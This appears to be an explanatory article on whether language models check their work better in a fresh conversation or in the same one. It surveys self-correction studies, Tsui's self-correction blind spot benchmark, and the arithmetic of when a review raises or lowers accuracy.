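# Fresh-context review and in-context self-review by language models

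## What are the two ways of having a model check its own work?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A company trains it on a large amount of text, then trains it further to answer requests. People use these models through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, in a chat window or a programming tool. The models make mistakes, and an easy remedy is to have the same model check its work before anyone relies on it.

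A user can ask the model to check its work in the conversation where it produced that work, with everything written so far still in view. This is in-context self-review. The user can also open a new conversation, paste in the finished work and ask for a check there, so that the reviewing model sees nothing of the conversation that led to it. This is fresh-context review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compares the new conversation to a colleague who reviews code without having written it. The analogy is imperfect because a colleague has a different brain, while the new conversation runs the same model. The two reviews differ only in the text in the model's context.

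### What a new conversation leaves behind

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text available to a model when it writes its next token. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. Training sets the model's weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people chat with the model. An instance is one run of a model on one context. Two instances of the same model have the same weights, and therefore the same training, but neither has access to what the other has read or written.

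A model seems to remember earlier turns of a conversation because it receives their text again with each new request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface through which software reaches Claude is stateless by default, meaning it keeps nothing between requests, so the software sends the full conversation history every time. Some newer options let the provider's servers store the history instead, but the model still has to read it, and OpenAI, for one, still bills all the earlier input of a chained conversation at every turn. A new conversation starts without the earlier text, so the model has no memory of what it said.

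Even the tenth turn of a conversation is a new computation over a long text, and the whole conversation counts as one instance only because each turn receives everything that preceded it. Song rejects the comparison between fresh-context review and a person spotting a mistake after a night's sleep, because fresh-context review only removes information from the model's input. Nothing happens to a model between sessions, so a gap of one second has the same effect as a gap of one year.

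Starting a new session does not always remove the earlier context, because some tools give a model notes from earlier sessions or let it open files. A new session is therefore a fresh context only if someone has checked what the reviewer can access. In a follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a different model do some reviews through a command-line agent that could read its working directory, but kept no record of which directory that was. None of the findings mentioned the answer key, though Song concedes that this does not rule out access to it.

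### Role labels and reasoning traces

A model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, describes the conversion in its guide *Chat templates*. The software joins a list of messages, each with a role and content, into one sequence, usually with control tokens that mark where a message begins or ends and whose it is. The common role labels are "user", "assistant" (the model itself) and "system" (standing instructions), and many formats add one for tool output. The control tokens vary between models, even between two fine-tuned from the same base, and each model learns its own set during training.

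Developers can write a model's earlier messages themselves, as Anthropic's documentation tells them, so a role label doesn't show who actually wrote the text. An experimenter can put an error the model never made under the model's own label, or move the model's own words into a user message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put errors under the model's label and found that many models correct them far less readily there than under the user's label. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot. The method requires a model that will continue a half-finished answer it didn't write, which developers call a prefill. Anthropic accepts prefills for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for all others. Tsui worked mainly with open models because most closed models don't offer the necessary control.

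When a reasoning model reviews its work in the same conversation, it often cannot reread its reasoning trace, the long series of intermediate steps it wrote before answering. In these steps, the model often tries a path, abandons it and starts again. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. In that guide's multi-turn example, the messages carry over from one step to the next, but the reasoning tokens are dropped. Anthropic keeps earlier traces by default on its newer large models and strips them on older ones and on the small Haiku models. If an experiment is described only as having a model review its work in the same conversation, readers still have to find out whether the model could see its earlier trace.

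### One function, two reviews

Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that counts the working days between two dates. Python's `weekday()` numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The model writes a function that skips a date when `weekday() >= 6`. This skips only Sundays, so Saturdays count as working days. The correct test is `>= 5`. Song planted this flaw in a business-day calculator and classed it as critical.

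In in-context self-review, the user asks the model to check the function in the same conversation. The context then holds the original request, the function under the assistant label, perhaps the trace, and any discussion along the way. In fresh-context review, the user copies the function into a new conversation and asks the model to check it, so the context holds only the function and that request. Song writes the contrast as a pair of conditional probabilities. The fresh reviewer draws its findings from P(findings | work), and the in-context reviewer draws them from P(findings | work, *G*), where *G* is the transcript that produced the work. This notation hides a difficulty because *G* combines several things, and at least five things can change when it is removed.

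| What may change | Review in the same conversation | Review in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Role label on the function | the model's own | usually the user's |
| Reasoning trace | present or absent, depending on the model | absent |
| Original request | visible | absent unless the user pastes it in |
| Authorship | evident from the transcript | unstated, though the style may give it away |
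| Length of the context | the whole conversation | the function and a short instruction |

Each of these could plausibly affect the outcome, though not necessarily in the same direction. If the user had written in the original request that the shop opens six days a week and Saturdays count, then `>= 6` would be correct, and a fresh reviewer who never saw the request would report an error where there is none. A line in the trace such as "Saturday is 6" might lead a reviewer straight to the mistake, or might reassure a reviewer who accepts it without checking.

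The two methods also differ in context length. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens in a context grows. Song puts a typical production session at 50,000 tokens or more and the material for a fresh review at about 5,000. A fresh reviewer might do better only because its context is shorter. If so, who wrote the work wouldn't matter, and trimming the old conversation would work just as well as starting a new one.

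Authorship and the role label usually match, but an experimenter can make them differ by telling a fresh instance that it wrote the function earlier, or by telling the original instance that a colleague has since rewritten it. Even Tsui's tightly controlled design, which keeps the question and the error identical, cannot vary the label alone, because moving the error from the model's answer to the user's message also moves it to a different turn. Tsui therefore makes a claim only about conversational role, not authorship.

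If each of the five factors can be either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations. The usual comparison between "same chat" and "new chat" tests only two of them, which differ in almost every factor. If the new chat does better, a user learns something useful about those two options but very little about why, since any of the factors, or several together, could be responsible. The effects could also cancel out if losing the request hurts a reviewer about as much as losing the clutter helps, and the experimenter would then record no difference. Song acknowledges a similar problem in the session-separation experiments, where the fresh reviewer saw neither the request nor the conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. To learn which factor matters, an experimenter has to change one at a time and hold the others constant.

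### Finding, fixing and leaving alone

"Checking" covers three abilities: finding an error, fixing it, and leaving correct work alone. A model can have one without the others. A reviewer finds the error if it reports that the function misses Saturdays, and fixes it if it changes the test to `>= 5`. It might find the error but then write `>= 4`, which makes Friday a day off. A reviewer given a correct function should leave it unchanged, which is harder when the instruction is to look for mistakes.

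The third ability determines whether review is worth having. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. If a review fixes 10 of the 30 wrong answers but spoils 12 of the right ones, the user pays for the review and ends up with 68 right answers instead of 70.

Tsui and Song measure different parts of the checking process. Tsui counts a success when the model reaches the correct final answer despite the error, which requires both finding the error and fixing it. Song counts the errors a reviewer reports and does not score repairs. Song also put five errors into every piece of work, so the reviewers never saw an unaltered piece. A high score on one measure is weak evidence about the other, and neither study directly tests how often a reviewer would damage sound work.

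For reports of errors, researchers mostly use three numbers. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports. Say a longer version of the working-day program contains five real errors, and a reviewer makes four reports, two of them right. Then:

- precision = 2 / 4 = 50%
- recall = 2 / 5 = 40%
- F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 44%

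F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. People use it because it stays close to the lower of the two. A reviewer who made 100 reports that included all five errors would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. The ordinary average of those is 52.5%, but F1 is under 10%.

F1 gives false alarms and missed errors equal weight, although a hospital and a hobbyist would weigh them differently. A reviewer with 40% precision and 50% recall gets the same 44% as the one above. Song computes F1 for each review and then takes the mean, as many researchers do, and the result may not match the F1 calculated from average precision and recall. Suppose a second reviewer makes a single, correct report, for 100% precision, 20% recall and an F1 of 33%. The mean of the two reviewers' F1 scores is 39%, but their average precision is 75% and their average recall is 30%, which would give an F1 of 43%.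 Averaging alone can produce a gap of this size, so the gap does not indicate a mistake in the study.

### Injected and natural errors

All these measures require knowing where the errors are. The quickest way to know is for the experimenter to put errors in the text. These are called injected errors, as opposed to natural errors, which the tested model made itself.

Injecting errors lets the experimenter place the same error in two contexts and compare the results. When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may lack the knowledge to see it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. If the model corrects the error in one context but misses it in the other, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. Tsui built the benchmark around this argument. Natural errors don't allow the same comparison, because the experimenter selects errors that the model made and left uncorrected, so the model's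 success rate in its own turn is zero by construction. The experimenter can only measure how many of these errors the model catches in another context, and it remains unclear whether the model lacks the knowledge to see the ones it still misses.

Injected errors are less realistic than natural ones, and the Saturday flaw shows why this matters. Python also has `isoweekday()`, which numbers the days from 1 to 7, so `>= 6` would be correct with that function. A model might write the faulty line through a momentary slip, and a second look would then have a fair chance of catching it. Or its weights might encode the wrong numbering for `weekday()`, and a fresh instance with the same weights would probably approve the line for the same reason. Injecting the flaw into otherwise good code tests something closer to the first case. Injected errors also tend to lack the context that can accompany a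 natural error, such as a request that prompted it or reasoning in the trace that supports it. Fresh-context review removes this kind of context.

One of Tsui's three test sets consists of mathematical solutions in which a language model made mistakes without being prompted to. These mistakes are realistic, but they still count as injected because the models under test did not make them.

Injecting errors also leaves a flaw in the scoring, because the work may already have contained other errors. Song's scoring counts a correct report of one of these as a false alarm, which lowers precision and F1. With natural errors, recall is hard to measure, because nobody can know what share of the errors a reviewer found until somebody has found them all. Researchers who study natural errors therefore favour tasks with a known answer, such as school mathematics, but most of the everyday functions that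 people ask models to write have no answer key.

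## Can a model correct its own answer within the same conversation?

Researchers call this self-correction, or intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside help such as test results, a web search or an answer key. The term is broader than in-context self-review because it also covers experiments that paste the old answer into a new prompt instead of continuing the chat. In 2023, models that reviewed their own reasoning mostly ended up with fewer right answers than before. Several models from 2025 and 2026 do better, though the gains are often small. If a model is usually right, changing even a few right answers in every hundred to wrong ones can outweigh the errors it fixes.

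### Early optimism and the first checks

*Self-Refine* (2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. The same model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step and no extra training. It repeats the feedback and rewriting until the result meets some condition. In two of the paper's examples, a chat reply becomes more engaging and a piece of code becomes faster. On CommonGen-Hard, a writing test in which the model has to fit given concepts into its text, the score rose from 44 to 67.

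In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one first. They had four models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again with the review in context. This is in-context self-review because the question and the model's own working stay in the context. Two of their tests were GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered more than 1,200 questions on each, and the other models answered 200.

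| Model | Test | First answer (% right) | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
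| Llama 2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Accuracy did not improve in any row. Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tests, and Huang and colleagues also got gains when they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. GPT-3.5 then went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Stopping there prevents a review from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so even random guessing would raise the score. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a model that guessed among the options it hadn't yet tried would fix half of its wrong answers within two rounds. That would be a gain of about 12 points, compared with the 14 that GPT-3.5 gained.

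The writing gain in *Self-Refine* came from instructions in the feedback prompt that the model should have had from the start. With the original prompts, Huang and colleagues found that the process raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they wrote a first prompt that spelled out the whole task, the first drafts scored 81.8, and the Self-Refine procedure lowered the score to 75.1. Reviews also use model calls that could go to something else. When Huang and colleagues had three instances of GPT-3.5 debate each other's answers to GSM8K problems, they got 83.0% right using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses got 88.2%.

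The losses come from right answers that the model abandons. In the table, GPT-3.5 fell 37.7 points from 75.8% on CommonSenseQA, so it must have abandoned about half of its right answers, or more if it corrected any wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so a request to review leads the model to pick another. The wording of the request also matters. After one review, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked for "any serious problems", but only to 58.0% when it asked the model to verify its answer and explain.

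*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that self-correction works when the prompts are unbiased and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, is zero. This gives some reason to doubt the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results, for which Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 1. But they ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at zero, with a default prompt that told the model its answer could be correct or incorrect, and those models also lost accuracy.

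### Finding an error and fixing it

When a review fails, the model may have missed the error, or found it and failed to fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two abilities separately. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. Human annotators marked the solutions for four of the puzzles, and they agreed almost perfectly despite having no expertise in the subject.

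Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, reached at most 24.7%. Tyen and colleagues warn that its score is probably biased because they had selected the solutions by whether PaLM 2's final answers were right. On the solutions without a mistake, models that reasoned about each step in turn raised considerably more false alarms than models that gave one verdict on the whole solution.

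In the repair test, Tyen and colleagues cut each solution off just before its first wrong step. PaLM 2 rewrote that step, up to eight times, until it came out differently, and then finished the solution. On the shuffled-objects puzzle, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers but made 6.7% of the right answers wrong. Cutting at a random place corrected only 20.4% of the wrong answers. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding the mistake is the main bottleneck in self-correction.

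The repair test was easier than correcting a mistake in context, because the experimenters had deleted the mistake and everything after it. PaLM 2 could often write a better step from that clean start, but this is weaker evidence about errors that remain in its context. The finding test also didn't measure in-context self-review, since each model received the solution in a new prompt, much as a fresh reviewer would. A fresh context clearly didn't fix the 2023 models' difficulty in finding mistakes. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports the same weakness with students' maths solutions, even when models had the reference solution for comparison.

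*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) found that hints about where the error was made every tested model worse at correcting it. Claude also corrected 29% of its errors but detected only 10%. These results don't fit well with the idea that models fail to correct errors simply because they can't find them. A model can fix an error it hasn't found by solving the problem again and getting it right. *S²R* (2025), a study of how to train models to check themselves, suggests that this is common, since existing models tended to verify an answer by re-solving the problem even when the prompt told them not to. The hints may have hurt because they presumably left the faulty text in the context, whereas Tyen and colleagues removed it. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also used different models and tasks.

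*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, sorts experiments with conflicting results by where the feedback came from and by whether the first answer was the best the model could have given. They found no earlier work in which a prompted model's own feedback led to successful self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, and after large-scale fine-tuning (further training for the purpose). It also worked on a few tasks that suit it, such as those whose answers break into parts that the model can check separately.

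### Confidence against critique

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separately measures a model's ability to keep its right answers through a review, called confidence, and its ability to turn wrong answers into right ones, called critique. A model that never changes its answers would have perfect confidence but would correct no errors. When Yang and colleagues used prompts or worked examples to strengthen one ability, the other tended to weaken. Changing the format of the fine-tuning data improved both.

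A test in *S²R* shows a similar trade-off. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B checked its first answers to a set of maths problems in two ways. When it re-solved the problem, it accepted 87% of the right answers and caught 67% of the wrong ones. When it checked the existing solution without re-solving, it accepted only 77% of the right answers but caught 78% of the wrong ones. A user who cares more about catching errors than about leaving right answers alone would prefer the second method.

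In several recent studies, models have been weaker on confidence, the ability to keep a correct answer. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) examined failures in ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models on one simple task and three complex ones, and found that asking a model to review its answer could make it waver and drop a correct one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) traces the damage to the verification step. The tested models could not reliably recognise their own correct responses, so they kept trying to correct them and made them wrong after several rounds. Overall verification accuracy hides this problem, because a model can score well by flagging most wrong answers even if it also flags many right ones.

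### When another round pays

Let *A* be the share of answers that are right before a review. Let *c* be the correction rate, the share of wrong answers that the review makes right, and *e* the error-introduction rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The right answers afterwards are the ones that survived plus the ones that the review repaired:

new accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*c*

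Subtracting *A* gives the change:

change = (1 − *A*)*c* − *Ae*

The review therefore helps only if (1 − *A*)*c* is larger than *Ae*, or, dividing both sides by (1 − *A*)*e*, if

*c* / *e* > *A* / (1 − *A*)

Liu and Meng use this as a rule for when to run another round in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026). Reitich derives the same condition in *Correction and Corruption* (2026) and points out that it involves no theory of how models work. The condition only counts right and wrong answers, so it holds for any review of any set of answers that someone can score that way.

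If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, then *A* = 0.9 and *A*/(1 − *A*) = 9. Review raises this model's accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than nine times the share of right answers it spoils. For example, a review that fixes 20% of the 100 wrong answers gains 20 right answers. If it also spoils 2% of the 900 right answers, it loses 18, for a net gain of two. If it spoils 3%, it loses 27, for a net loss of seven.

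| Right before the review | *c* must exceed *e* by a factor of | Highest break-even *e* if the review fixes 20% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 75% | 3 | 6.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1% |

Reitich notes that when a model starts at 95% accuracy, a review that spoils more than 1 in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. GPT-4 started near that level on GSM8K, with 191 of 200 answers right, and had 183 right after one review. Since only nine answers were wrong at first, the review corrected between zero and nine of them and spoiled between eight and seventeen right ones. The published totals don't allow a more exact count. GPT-4 might have been quite good at correcting its mistakes and still have lost accuracy, because it had so few to correct.

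*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tested the Self-Refine procedure on 680 first answers from four models. Of these, 393 were wrong, which puts *A* at 42%. Self-Refine corrected 17.3% of the wrong answers and made 4.5% of the right ones wrong. The ratio of these rates is 3.8, far above the 0.73 needed for a gain at that starting accuracy, and accuracy rose by 8.1 points to 50.3%. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 90% would lose 2.3 points, and one that starts at about 79% would break even.

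The effect of repair in the test by Tyen and colleagues also depends on the starting accuracy. From the rates at which repair fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones on the shuffled-objects puzzle, they calculate that it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. So even when the model is given the location of the error, repair can lower accuracy if nearly all its answers were already right.

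The formula can also separate finding errors from fixing them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the correction rate into the chance that a checker flags a wrong claim and the chance that the model then repairs it. It splits the error-introduction rate into the chance that the checker flags a correct claim and the chance that the model then makes the claim wrong by rewriting it. For claims about molecular formulas, 22% were wrong at first, the checker flagged 82% of those, and the model repaired 97% of the flagged ones. Of every 100 claims, about four stayed wrong because the checker missed them and about 0.5 because the repair failed. This supports Tyen and colleagues' diagnosis, at least for that task.

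If both rates stayed constant, repeated reviews would move accuracy towards *c*/(*c* + *e*), whatever the starting point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe this convergence in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, where the distance to the limit shrinks by a constant factor each round. Reviews would therefore raise a model's accuracy if it started below the limit and lower it if it started above. The rates probably change between rounds, though, because the errors that survive one review are likely to be the harder ones.

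### Models of 2025 and 2026

Liu and Meng tested the rule on GSM8K, the harder maths problems in MATH, and StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of everyday reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed level for o4-mini, and fell for GPT-5 and four other models. That makes eight models, but the abstract gives the total as seven, so the number that lost accuracy is uncertain by one.

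The three that avoided a loss introduced errors at a rate below 0.5%. Liu and Meng treat this rate as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful self-correction, but it more likely reflects the particular models and tests. The formula has no fixed threshold, and in the test above Self-Refine made 4.5% of right answers wrong yet still produced a clear gain, because those models had many wrong answers to correct.

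Liu and Meng's experiment with prompts is stronger evidence that the losses come from models changing correct answers to wrong ones. When they prompted GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it, its error-introduction rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can't cause a loss of more than two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several. The gain was small, and Liu and Meng suspect that raising the correction rate would require further training.

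It is less clear how closely these rounds resemble an ordinary chat. In *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, the same study under an earlier title, Liu and Meng define each round as a call that receives the question, the previous answer and a request to refine it. The definition doesn't include earlier answers or any hidden reasoning trace, and it doesn't specify whether the previous answer carries the model's own role label. On the five factors that separate the two kinds of review, such a call lies somewhere between the old conversation and a new one.

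*SIRIS* (2026) tests some of the newest models on recommendations that rest on flawed computer simulations. The model judges whether the flaw changes the conclusion, then reviews its choice. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 correct ones wrong, which raised its judgment score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra gained only one point, with 17 corrections and 15 new errors. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by accepting valid recommendations that they had wrongly rejected. Review can therefore also correct excessive criticism, an effect that can't be seen in tests that include no valid work.

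*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) gives a more favorable assessment of current models. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, covers commonsense questions, mathematics and code. The paper reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 started with high accuracy and improved consistently with repeated refinement, though longer chains of correction brought diminishing returns. However, some of the methods tested search the web, so the paper's overall conclusion also covers models that use information from outside their own context.

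Some recent models still struggle to judge their own answers, even on problems whose answer is a single whole number. *The Self-Verification Cliff* had models write eight solutions to each of 86 competition maths problems and then pick one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one for only 41.9%. The models tested were small and fast. Choosing among several answers also differs from reviewing one in the same conversation, but both depend on much the same judgment.

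Training can help a model correct itself, as Kamoi and colleagues found. In *S²R*, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model to verify and correct its own answers, first on about 3,100 examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 81.6%. Some of that increase may come from better first answers, so it doesn't directly measure what a review adds. The task also matters. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues against asking whether self-correction works in general, because a model may be able to check an answer against explicit constraints but have no comparable way to check a chain of reasoning.

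Other material in the context can also change how often a model corrects errors or introduces them. Reitich had a model revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the context also included material from a second model, meant to help, it broke 100, with the same programs, core instruction and tests. Because the extra text came from another model, the experiment doesn't test fresh-context review, but it does show that we can't assume a rate measured in the old conversation will hold in a new one.

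## Does a model fix an error more readily when someone else is said to have made it?

Most of the models in Tsui's experiments corrected a wrong answer more readily when it appeared in a user's message than when the same answer appeared in their own turn, often by a wide margin. On average, 14 non-reasoning models were 64.5% less successful at correcting errors in their own turn. Reasoning models showed little or no difference. But Tsui didn't ask any of these models to check anything, so the 64.5% figure is weaker evidence about review than it first appears.

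Tsui published the benchmark in 2025 and revised the paper for COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The average is the same in both versions. The revision adds puzzles from outside mathematics and a test on natural errors. The test on natural errors matters most for anyone deciding whether to open a new chat.

### The same error in two places

Suppose a user asks, "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" In the internal condition, the assistant's turn already contains the text "The answer is 3." The model continues from there and can either write a correction or produce the control token that ends its turn. In the paper's example, it ends its turn immediately, leaving 3 as its answer.

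In the external condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes its reply from the beginning. This time it tells the user that the answer is wrong, gives 2, explains addition at length and suggests a calculator or counting blocks. The model can obviously add 1 and 1, but whether it corrected the error depended on whether the 3 was in the user's message or in its own output.

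The two contexts contain the same words and differ only in the control tokens. Both include the question, their lengths are nearly the same, and neither has an earlier conversation. This makes the comparison much cleaner than one between an old chat and a new one.

Tsui ran the models at a temperature of zero, allowed each up to 1,024 tokens, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every completion with the correct answer. He also read 100 samples from each dataset by hand. Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 95.0% of a sample of 238 completions. Scoring mistakes at the 5% rate of disagreement could not produce gaps as large as the ones he reports.

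Only the final answer is scored, so a model in the external condition could get credit by ignoring the user's attempt and solving the problem from scratch. External accuracy therefore combines the ability to correct a mistake with the ability to answer the question.

### Three sets of errors

The simplest dataset, SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5"), has 286 items that require no reasoning. The wrong answers are off by one or flipped. If a model leaves one uncorrected, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

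GSM8K-SC has 1,313 items based on grade-school maths problems. GPT-4.1 received a correct solution, a type of mistake and a step number, and rewrote the solution with that mistake in that step so that it reached a different answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then followed the faulty reasoning to confirm that it led to a wrong answer.

The 448 items in PRM800K-SC are solutions containing errors that a language model made on its own. One solution counts the ways to seat a Senate committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent around a table with the members of each party together. It correctly finds two ways to arrange the three groups, but then counts 5!/2 = 60 orders for the Democrats and another 60 for the Republicans, which gives 2 × 60 × 60 = 7,200. Each group of five sits in a row within the circle, so it has 5! = 120 possible orders, and the right answer is 28,800. The mistake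 is plausible because dividing by two is sometimes correct in problems about circular arrangements.

### How the blind spot is calculated

For each model, Tsui takes the share of items it gets right when the error is in its own turn (internal accuracy) and the share it gets right when the error is in the user's message (external accuracy). Then:

blind spot = 1 − internal accuracy / external accuracy

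The blind spot is 0 for a model that does equally well in both conditions, and 1, or 100%, for a model that corrects some external errors but no internal ones. It is negative if the model does better with errors in its own turn. If external accuracy is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

The paper gives the accuracy in each condition averaged over the models, and the formula can be applied to those averages.

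| Dataset | Internal accuracy | External accuracy | Blind spot from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 45% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 62.0% | 68% |

For GSM8K-SC, the calculation is 1 − 0.183/0.881 = 1 − 0.208 = 0.792, or about 79%. The models were only about a fifth as successful when the errors were in their own turn as when the errors were in the user's message.

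Averaging the blind spots of individual models can give a different result from calculating one blind spot from their average accuracies. Suppose one model corrects 90% of external errors and 45% of internal ones, for a blind spot of 50%, and a weaker model corrects 20% and 2%, for a blind spot of 90%. The average of the two blind spots is 70%. Pooling the accuracies first gives 1 − 47/110, or 57%, because it weights each model by its external accuracy. Tsui defines the blind spot per model and then averages, which weights all models equally. On PRM800K-SC, where the accuracies of all 14 models are available, the pooled blind spot is 67.8% and the average of the 14 separate ones is 68.5%, so the choice of method hardly matters there.

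The formula also compares totals without tracking whether the model corrects the same errors in both conditions. If a model corrects errors 1 to 8 out of ten when they are external and errors 7 to 10 when they are internal, its blind spot is 1 − 4/8 = 50%. But of the eight errors it corrects when they are external, it fails to correct six (75%) when they are internal. "Lost success" is therefore accurate only for the totals.

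### Results for non-reasoning models

All 14 models did better with external errors on PRM800K-SC, the most realistic of the three sets, but the size of the difference varied a great deal. Eight of them show the range:

| Model | Internal accuracy | External accuracy | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6% | 35.9% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.5% | 71.0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.5% | 77.5% | 39% |
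| Qwen3 235B, thinking off | 34.8% | 78.6% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15.4% | 61.2% | 75% |
| phi-4 | 9.2% | 71.4% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 18.1% | 89% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.6% | 49.6% | 97% |

A model with a smaller blind spot can still correct fewer of its own errors. Llama 3.3 70B has the smallest blind spot in the table, but Qwen3 235B corrected more errors in both conditions. Qwen3 235B's blind spot is larger only because it did so much better with external errors, so it would be the better choice for catching mistakes, with or without a new chat. A large blind spot can also rest on few solutions. Llama 3.1 8B corrected about 81 of the 448 solutions when they came from the user and about 9 when they were its own, and that difference of about 72 solutions produces a blind spot of 89%.

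The spread is even wider on the trivial questions. When Tsui reran the internal condition at a temperature of 0.6, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the SCLI5 errors in its own turn, and Qwen3 14B corrected 0.7%. Scout's blind spot on this dataset would be 2.4% if it corrected every external error, and smaller otherwise. Tsui calls the blind spot systematic, and reports that models with a large one on one dataset tend to have a large one on the others. That seems fair as a description of the average. But the failure is almost total in one model and almost absent in another, so it looks more like a result of how each company trained its models than a limit on what such models can do.

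The token limit made little difference to most models. DeepSeek-V3 was the main exception. When its limit was raised from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, its external accuracy on PRM800K-SC rose from 77.5% to 93.8%, probably because it had room to finish its solutions, but its internal accuracy rose only from 47.5% to 50.9%. Its blind spot grew from 39% to 46%, so the shorter limit had made this model's blind spot look smaller than it was.

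Replies to external errors also contained more of what Tsui calls correction markers, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". On GSM8K-SC, these markers appeared 179.5% more often than in replies to internal errors, and on PRM800K-SC they appeared 73.6% more often.

The 64.5% average counts all 14 models equally, and seven are from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Meta's Llama family. These were open models that were convenient to test, and a different selection would give a different number. Tsui also found the blind spot in closed models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. It also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% on puzzles that included logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. These puzzles come from the collection of marked solutions that Tyen and colleagues built to test whether models can find mistakes.

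### Reasoning models

The clearest comparisons are between models developed from the same original model. DeepSeek made reasoning versions of Llama models by training them further on about 600,000 reasoning traces, which include passages where a model detects an error and backtracks.

| Model | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 97% | 89% |
| DeepSeek's 8B reasoning version | 49% | 13% | 0.5% |
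| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 69% | 32% |
| DeepSeek's 70B reasoning version | 11% | −3% | −5% |

The negative values mean that the 70B reasoning model did slightly better with errors in its own turn. On GSM8K-SC, it reached the right answer for 91.6% of internal errors and 88.9% of external ones. Differences this small may be noise, but they give some reason to doubt that every model corrects errors more readily when they are attributed to someone else.

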